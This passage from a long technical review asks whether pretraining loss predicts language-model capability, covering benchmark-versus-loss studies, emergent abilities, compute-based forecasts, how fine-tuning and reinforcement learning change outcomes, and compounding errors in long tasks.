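| C4 | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two transformers have the same average loss on general text, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Most of this gap comes from MMLU, where the model trained on educational pages has a loss of 2.24 and the model trained on C4 has a loss of 5.33. The C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag and on a test of physical common sense. So we can't tell from the average loss on general text which model is more capable, or whether either is better at everything.

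Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They rely on it to draw conclusions about large models from experiments on small ones. They add that the correspondence can hold even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be.

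Further support comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which compares models of different sizes that used different strategies for expanding their training data. Plotted against loss on held-out text, average accuracy fell on one curve for all the runs, and the loss on correct answers fell on another.

Even when models train on the same data, a lower loss does not always mean better test scores. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tests. The mismatch was larger in Nakamura's experiments, described earlier, where adding experts lowered the loss but made the models worse at school mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared fewer kinds of network, so their finding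 that design barely matters may not extend to very deep models or to models with many experts.

### Equal loss, different transfer

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied what happens when almost no reducible loss remains. Nobody can study this with human text, so they generated simplified text from sources whose probabilities they knew. Their models filled in a missing word from the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models further on classification tasks, or trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations.

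Larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models also kept improving on the tasks if pretraining continued after the loss had stopped falling. A lookup table that stores the true probability of every missing word has no reducible loss, yet a classifier that used its probabilities did worse than one that used a trained network's representations.

Two models with zero reducible loss assign the same probabilities to anything people write, so they respond in the same way to ordinary prompts. They can still differ internally, and this difference matters when developers train them further.

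*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that some models trained on real text also reached different accuracy on reasoning problems after fine-tuning, despite similar pretraining loss. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. The value that gave the lowest pretraining loss didn't always give the best final model.

The mismatch can be much larger outside human language. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested how well the models could learn to predict 36 chemical properties. More parameters, more data and longer training all lowered the pretraining loss. Larger models usually predicted the properties better too, but more data and longer training soon stopped improving the predictions.

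With longer training, performance peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data. For 26 of the 36 properties, a simple classifier or regression on the model's representations tended to get worse as the pretraining loss fell. The models' loss on the test molecules was also falling, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain the decline.

A likely reason is that a molecule's string describes its structure but not, for example, whether it blocks HIV. A model can become very good at filling in missing symbols without learning anything about HIV. Human text, by contrast, often contains the answers to test questions, along with explanations. The chemistry models also had no more than about 200 million parameters, so the study is weak evidence about large language models. It does show that a falling loss on the right kind of data isn't enough if the task depends on something the data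 doesn't record.

### Why scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. By this definition, an emergent ability can't be predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

Some of these jumps come from the way a test is scored. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all 20 are right. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, its chance of producing the whole answer is p^20, which equals e^(−20 × loss), where the loss is in nats per token of the answer:

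| Probability of each correct token | Loss on the answer (nats per token) | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% |

Between 90% and 99%, the loss falls by less than 0.1 nats per token, but the success rate rises from 12% to 82%. A researcher who recorded only the success rate might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent abilities are artefacts of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact-match scores can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

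A forecaster can't predict the score on a multiple-choice test from the loss on the correct answer alone, because the score also depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that puts 40% on the correct option out of four. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one wrong option.

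A model's loss on the correct answer can improve even as it starts getting the question wrong. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 30% to the correct option and no more than 25% to any other, so it answers correctly. A better-trained model assigns 40% to the correct option but 45% to a plausible wrong one. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but the score drops from 1 to 0.

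Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the scoring method matters, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When they instead divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

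Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the model's answer, so the effects don't cancel out. The wrong options also tend to become more probable as compute increases, along with the correct one. Among questions where the correct option has the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude.

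Du and colleagues tested whether the flat scores on their exam questions came from the choice of metric. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and it also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities (lower is better), improved earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, by spreading its probability more evenly. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

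This is evidence that not every threshold comes from the scoring, but it doesn't show that the models had learned nothing before the threshold. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a Mamba model got better at predicting the correct ARC Challenge answers, with its loss on them falling along a smooth curve, even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. For some tasks, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups with quite different scores. Whether a threshold comes from the model or from the test, forecasters can't locate it using only the scores of models whose loss is still above it.

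### How often does the trend hold?

The strongest evidence against predicting scores from loss comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Several earlier studies had found that scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed data that Samir Gadre and colleagues published in 2024, covering 46 tasks. They plotted the models' scores on each task against their loss on held-out text and classified the patterns. Scores closely followed a line on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied widely around a trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

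They also compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama, and found that the choice of held-out text can change the result. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same relation between loss and HellaSwag scores. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering a series of questions about a passage, changing the held-out text reversed which group scored higher at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, so models trained on it predict code well without necessarily being better at understanding passages.

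Finally, they compared Gadre's results with those of Ian Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both teams used. The two teams' trends clearly differed on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, for example, scores changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's data showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared in Gadre's data, which covered a wider range of losses.

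The 39% figure describes one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general rate of success. Some of the irregular tasks may have been too hard for most of the models. If so, we would expect a flat line or a sudden rise, given the thresholds Du and colleagues found. Tasks on which models that predict text better score worse are a more serious problem, because a forecaster who extends an early upward trend would get even the direction wrong.

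These results are compatible with the perplexity-capability correspondence. Two models with the same training data and the same loss can have the same score on a task even if scores on that task follow no simple curve. Nicholas Lourie led both the critical study and *Small-Scale Experiments*, which relies on the correspondence. Developers can use the correspondence to test whether two ways of training produce equally good models, but forecasters also need to know how scores change as the loss falls.

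### Predicting scores from compute

Forecasters might do better by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from training compute. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they used the formula

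−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are different for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve, with the largest gains in the middle. For example, if the right-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in compute, accuracy could rise from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The formula has accuracy approaching 100% with unlimited compute, so it has no equivalent of the irreducible loss E. Mislabelled or ambiguous questions make 100% impossible on many real tests, so Krajewski and colleagues also provide a version with a lower ceiling.

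They compared this direct formula with the usual two-step methods, which predict a loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. They fitted all the methods to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula was wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average, while the two-step methods were wrong by 4 to 5 points. The loss tracked accuracy closely within the experiment, but small errors in predicting the loss became larger errors in predicted accuracy.

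The direct method has some of the same limits. Krajewski and colleagues say their results apply to a particular data mixture and training method. Models trained only on C4 did no better than chance at programming and mathematics. Predictions were also unreliable until a model was trained with enough compute to score clearly above chance. A 6.7-fold extrapolation is useful to a developer planning the next model, but the forecast for a 10,000-token paper extends the Chinchilla law by a factor of up to two billion.

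### When can loss be compared between models?

The simplest requirement for comparing models' losses is a common unit. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 characters, while another has a loss of 2.2 nats per token and its tokens average 4.8 characters. The first model has the lower loss per token but the higher loss per character, at 0.72 bits against 0.66. Measuring loss in bits per byte or bits per character corrects for the difference in token length. Models with the same tokenizer don't need this conversion.

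The models also have to predict the same text with the same amount of context, so Huang and colleagues gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. None of the models should have trained on the text, because a model that has memorised it will have a low loss whatever its other abilities.

A lower loss on a text means only that a model predicts that text better. To conclude that the model will also do better on tests, we need to know that the models being compared were trained on the same data, or at least that the text closely matches the tests. Under either condition, loss is a good guide to which of several ordinary base models is stronger, although models with unusual network designs can be exceptions.

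Developers' own figures often meet only some of these conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The models all predicted the same text, so the later ones are much better at predicting OpenAI's code. But they probably didn't all train on the same data. If the recent models trained on more or better code, their loss on this sample could have fallen much faster than their other abilities improved.

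Anthropic responded in December with a loss curve for its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The two curves therefore don't show which company has the better base model.

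Forecasts of transformative AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Depending on the fit, a model that could write a 10,000-token paper would need between 7,000 and 800,000 times as much text as the largest dataset behind the Chinchilla law. Its developers couldn't collect that much of the same kind of text, so they would have to train on something else. That would change the relation between loss and test scores by an amount that nobody can work out from the earlier models.

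## What do post-training and reasoning do to the link between loss and capability?

The models in these comparisons were mostly base models, but the AI systems people use have also had post-training. A target for the base model's loss doesn't account for the examples and rewards developers use in post-training, or for how much the model writes before it answers. Depending on these factors, developers can turn one base model, with one pretraining loss, into systems of very different ability.

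### One base model, several outcomes

Post-training for reasoning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less probable. Researchers often report the result as pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

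pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The same base model can end up in very different places, as Aphale and Liu (2026) found in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on the same 5,000 problems for different numbers of passes. Every version then had the same reinforcement learning:

| Passes through the fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Highest pass@10 during reinforcement learning |
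|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst result afterwards. The training algorithm learns from differences between eight attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing if all eight fail. This happens more than half the time if the success rate drops below 8.3%. Extra fine-tuning had made the model's attempts more alike, and in one run the most fine-tuned version's success rate fell to 2% within 200 steps.

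The size of the effect is uncertain. The test had only 40 problems, and a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem gave a much smaller pass@10 gap (60% versus 55%). With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the amount of fine-tuning made little difference. But all five Qwen versions came from one base model, so pretraining loss can't explain any of the differences between them.

Large changes in ability can also correspond to tiny changes in loss. Suppose a base model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing a correct 1,000-token solution, and post-training raises this to one in two. The probability is then 500 times higher, which is an increase of 6.2 nats in log probability. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.006 nats per token, less than the forecasters' target of 0.0088.

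### How longer answers help

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers longer as well as more accurate. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied the connection between length and accuracy using the simple task of saying whether a string of 50 bits has an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples had long answers that gave the running result after each bit, and the rest had short answers that gave only the final result.

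The long answers are easy to learn because each step needs only the previous result and the next bit. To give a short answer, a model has to combine all 50 bits at once, which takes an impractical amount of data to learn. After pretraining on about 13 million examples, the model still did no better than chance when it always chose the most probable next token. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to nearly 100%, while its answers grew from 1 token to 50.

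The model had already learned the long method during pretraining but rarely used it. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it gave a long answer 25% of the time and was always right. The other 75% of the time it gave a short answer, which was a guess and was right half the time. Long answers therefore made up 40% of its correct answers. If the model learns to imitate its own correct answers, it gives long answers 40% of the time in the next round, then 57%, 73% and 84%. The ratio of long to short answers doubles each round.

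The same reasoning explains the model's failure when it always chose the most probable token. Every long answer begins with the first bit of the input, and half of the short answers match that bit by chance, so the model writes that bit first. If long answers make up a share s of the data, continuing then has weight s and stopping has weight (1 − s)/2. Continuing is therefore more probable only if s is more than one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments.

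Reinforcement learning would have made this model much worse at predicting its original training data. If it still gives short answers 1% of the time, the figures are roughly:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most probable tokens | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance of a long answer | 25% | 99% |
| Loss on the original data (nats per answer) | 1.1 | 4.0 |
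| Reducible loss (nats per answer) | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The reducible loss has increased more than sixfold because three quarters of the original answers are short and the model now almost never gives short answers.

Web text has a similar imbalance, because people usually publish their conclusions without most of the working. A model that writes out every step may therefore solve more problems while predicting web pages less well. After post-training, developers no longer want the model to continue text as a web page would, so loss on web text isn't a natural measure of it. A forecaster can still measure the base model's loss, but that describes only the model before post-training.

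Tsilivis and colleagues found the same behaviour in models learning to multiply, and in Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems. Their explanation assumes that the pretraining data contains some correct long answers. When they started reinforcement learning too early, answers could get longer without becoming reliably correct.

### The coverage profile

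Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the useful question about a base model is therefore whether it gives good answers enough probability for them to turn up in N attempts. They measure this with the coverage profile. If p(y|x) is the probability of a response y to a prompt x under the source of the data, and q(y|x) is its probability under the model, then

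Cov_N = the probability, over responses from the source, that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

A high value means poor coverage, despite the name. Suppose the source gives an answer 30% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 3,000, so this answer counts as a failure of coverage for N = 1,000 but not for N = 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of correct answers is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where the model makes N attempts and a checker picks the best.

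The coverage profile and the KL divergence both describe the log ratio ln(p/q). The KL divergence is its average, and Cov_N is the share of responses for which it is at least ln N. A low average limits how often the ratio can be very high. If a share c of responses have a log ratio of at least ln N, they add at least c × ln N to the average. Other responses can have negative log ratios, but together they can't lower the average by more than c. The KL divergence is therefore at least c × (ln N − 1), which gives

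Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

This looks like the connection that forecasters need, because a lower reducible loss guarantees better coverage. But the KL divergence in the bound is for the whole response. By the chain rule, it adds up over tokens. The table applies the bound with N = 1,000, assuming that the model's reducible loss on the responses equals its average:

| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Length of response (tokens) | KL of whole response (nats) | Limit on coverage failure |
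|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Chinchilla) | 10 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 0.25 (Chinchilla) | 100 | 25 | None |
| 0.0088 (forecasters' target) | 100 | 0.88 | 15% |
| 0.0088 (forecasters' target) | 1,000 | 8.8 | None |
| 0.0088 (forecasters' target) | 10,000 | 88 | None |

"None" means that the formula's upper limit on the failure rate is above 100%, which any model meets. Even at the forecasters' target, guaranteeing a failure rate of 10% or less for a 10,000-token paper would take about 10^383 attempts.

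Models can do far better than this worst case. Suppose one outcome in 10,000 never appears in the training data, and the model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but coverage fails only one time in 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is very large, with a bound that needn't grow with response length. The proof assumes that the true source is among the models that training could find.

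They also trained small transformers to find routes through graphs of different lengths. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the route, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. The divergence grew because a small share of the graphs were too hard to learn, and these added more loss when they were longer.

### When a lower KL divergence means fewer correct answers

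In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence and success can move in opposite directions. Each graph had four valid routes, and the model had to reproduce the one a teacher program had chosen. The teacher followed one rule for 90% of graphs and the opposite rule for the other 10%. A hidden property of each graph, too hard for the model to learn, determined which rule applied.

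The KL divergence fell throughout training. Coverage improved at first, then worsened as the model increasingly favoured the common rule. The KL divergence predicted pass@N about as well as the coverage profile for small N, but less well for large N.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a model can't tell which rule applies, so it chooses between two routes with fixed probabilities:

| Probability of the common rule's route | KL divergence (nats) | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
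|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Moving from 50% to 90% halves the KL divergence and improves results when the model gets one attempt. Results get worse with eight attempts, because the model now samples the correct route for the rarer graphs only 10% of the time.

Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the model couldn't fit both kinds of graph, so the result proves the conflict is possible but not that it is common in human text. Coverage also has limits as a forecasting tool. Calculating it requires the true probabilities of the text, as does calculating the KL divergence. It treats differently worded solutions as different responses, although any of them might be correct. Good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling, but nobody knows the minimum that reinforcement learning requires.

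### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that loss predicts the final result comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

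Four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, went through reinforcement learning from different points in pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. Shen and colleagues fitted the pass@1 scores with

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, training tokens) × log10(reinforcement learning compute / 10^20)

The function f gives the score after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g gives the improvement from each further tenfold increase in that compute. The fitted f is about 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × loss), so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 nats per token raises the predicted score from 24% to 43%. The improvement g was larger for models that had trained on more games.

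The fit for f had an R² of 0.98, meaning that loss accounted for 98% of the variation in scores. Before reinforcement learning, a similar curve accounted for only 70%. The rank correlation between loss and score also strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the models received more reinforcement learning. In the ten runs with the smallest model, a lower pretraining loss went with a higher estimated ceiling under unlimited reinforcement learning.

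To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage points when they used the run's measured loss, and 1.9 when they predicted the loss from the model's size and training data. When they left out a whole model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. The formula was less reliable at predicting how much a particular run would improve, partly because many runs improved very little.

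Loss was less informative about how reinforcement learning would affect performance when models had many attempts at each problem. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more.

Shen and colleagues also tested 14 copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of training on mostly mathematical text. Copies with lower pretraining loss again scored higher on mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. But all 14 came from one training run, in which loss fell as the amount of data grew, so the test can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more data.

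The chess results have a similar limitation. All the models were trained on the same collection of games and had the same kind of post-training, so the experiments didn't test whether equal losses on different data lead to equal results. The close fit is for medium-difficulty puzzles, because the stronger models had little room to improve on easy ones. Chess also has exact rules for checking answers and doesn't require knowledge of the world, which probably makes the outcome easier to predict than for language.

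### Predicting the gain

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how soon reinforcement learning can start. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of general and mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from the earliest copies didn't improve at all and are not included in these figures.

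A base model's pass@N predicted its pass@N after reinforcement learning well, but not how much it would gain. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text did better than the smaller model on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining led to a much larger gain. Since a larger model trained on the same text normally has a lower loss, this suggests that the content of a model's pretraining text can matter more to the gain from reinforcement learning than how well the model predicts text in general.

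Scores after fine-tuning can also be a poor guide to scores after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments, the score after fine-tuning accounted for only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Models that were fine-tuned on the same examples many times, or only on short and easy ones, often did well after fine-tuning but then improved less during reinforcement learning.

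Base models also responded differently to identical post-training. With more fine-tuning examples, Mistral-Nemo-12B improved both before and after reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model also improved substantially before reinforcement learning, but its score afterward stayed the same.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors, pass@N with a large N and the fine-tuned model's loss on reasoning examples it hadn't seen. Aphale and Liu report that the two together accounted for 94% of the variation. So loss can be very useful for predicting the result of reinforcement learning, but this is a fine-tuned model's loss on worked solutions, not a base model's loss on web text.

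More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, according to a 2025 study by Jacob Springer and colleagues cited in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots. But in the chess experiments, more pretraining improved the scores of fine-tuned models throughout the range tested. Extra training that lowers the loss therefore usually helps, but a forecaster can't assume it always will.

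### Does reinforcement learning sharpen or create ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) argues that it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, which researchers call sharpening. After reinforcement learning, models did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts.

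For example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. After reinforcement learning, it solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has tripled to 30%, but its pass@256 has fallen to about 50%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Without outside help, a model trains only on its own answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among answers the base model could already give.

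Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also argue for sharpening. They tested a small language model at 13 points during reinforcement learning, and its pass@1 on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 was 94.5% at the start, which they take as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. But pass@256 also rose, to 96.9%, so sharpening doesn't obviously explain the whole change.

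The main reply is that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) points out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts almost certainly has a pass@256 of nearly 100% on it. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can concentrate the model's answers on a few approaches and so make other problems harder to solve. In the paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 barely changed pass@1, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

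Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. The researchers then updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, where training can only make the failed approaches less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable. It is weaker evidence of entirely new abilities, because 256 failures don't prove that a model could never succeed. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

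Bansal and colleagues found that pass@32 fell when they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, but rose along with pass@1 when they applied it directly to the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, narrows the range of answers. Part of the base model's gain may come from learning the required answer format, which the reward encouraged. Also, 32 attempts are a less demanding test than 256.

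In chess, researchers can see the probability a model gives to every legal move instead of relying on samples. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Simple sharpening, which would raise every preferred move by the same rule, explained the changes only moderately well.

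Shen and colleagues also describe two earlier replies to Yue's team, both from 2025. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Yiyou Sun and colleagues found sudden improvements on some problems and complete failure on others.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. A model that makes a move 4% of the time can already make it if it gets 100 attempts, but it will rarely do so if it gets only one. This difference matters most when nobody can check the answers. A programmer can run 256 attempts through automatic tests and keep the one that works, but a scientist with 256 proposed explanations and no quick way to test them benefits much less from having the right one among them.

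Both sides agree that the outcome of post-training depends heavily on the base model, which matters for forecasting. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement learning runs from the same base model tend to fix the same problems, and that these problems are specific to that base model. Average loss is a single number, so it can't be used to identify them.

### Same recipe, different recipe

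One way to reconcile these results is that loss ranks the potential of base models trained with the same recipe, but doesn't determine how capable they become under different recipes. The chess experiments support the claim about ranking, at least for single attempts. Bansal's work with mathematical text and Aphale and Liu's work with fine-tuning support the claim about different recipes.

But even within one recipe, a model with lower loss isn't guaranteed to be more capable. In the graph experiment, loss and pass@N for large N stopped tracking each other within a single training run, and Springer's result suggests that too much pretraining can reduce what fine-tuning achieves. Loss is most reliable for comparing ordinary models that differ in size or amount of training, have the same post-training, and get one attempt per problem.

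A forecast would therefore have to specify the post-training as well as the loss. In the chess formula, a model with a higher loss can match the score of one with a lower loss if it gets more reinforcement learning, so no single loss corresponds to a given level of skill. The most efficient share of compute for reinforcement learning also rose with scale, from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for the 680-million-parameter one.

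The formula predicts that even a perfect predictor, with no reducible pretraining loss, would score higher with more reinforcement learning. The estimated loss floor for human chess games was 0.412 nats per token. Putting that loss into f gives a score of about 68% on medium puzzles after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, or between 61% and 76% if the floor is off by one standard error. These predictions extrapolate well beyond the models that Shen and colleagues trained.

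## Does loss per token show whether a model can complete long tasks?

An agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running programs, may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it finishes. Loss measures how well a model predicts text written by people, but an agent has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. People who judge a model by its loss might therefore overestimate how long it can work without going wrong.

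### Compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this objection in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and uses each as context for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of ruining the answer. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

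(1 − e)^n

With one fatal error per 1,000 tokens, this is 90% after 100 tokens, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000.

Fatal errors also add to the reducible loss. If people never make them, a model that makes one with a small probability e per token gives acceptable tokens e less probability in total, which adds about e nats to its loss per token. If all of Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.25 nats per token came from fatal errors, half of its texts would go wrong within three tokens. Models like Chinchilla write whole paragraphs that make sense, so most of their reducible loss must come from harmless differences, such as word choice.

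A similar argument comes from imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of someone who never leaves the road. At each step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving onto the grass, where it has no recording to copy and so never gets back. On average, it spends about 5 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off the road, because the program has twice as many chances to make its first mistake and, on average, twice as many steps left afterwards.

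In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length, even in a problem with three possible situations. One remedy is to let the program act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. If a single bad action does little damage, the total then grows only in proportion to the length.

### What a low loss guarantees

The mathematical reply is that loss on human text already accounts for a model's own mistakes. By the chain rule, the KL divergences at each token add up to the divergence between whole texts, and those texts include every mistake and whatever follows from it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on how far success rates can differ. If success depends only on the text, then

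difference in success rates ≤ √(n × reducible loss / 2)

where n is the number of tokens and the loss is in nats per token.

| Reducible loss (nats per token) | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Chinchilla) | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 0.0088 (forecasters' target) | 21 points | 66 points | No limit | No limit |
| 0.000002 | 0.3 points | 1 point | 3 points | 10 points |

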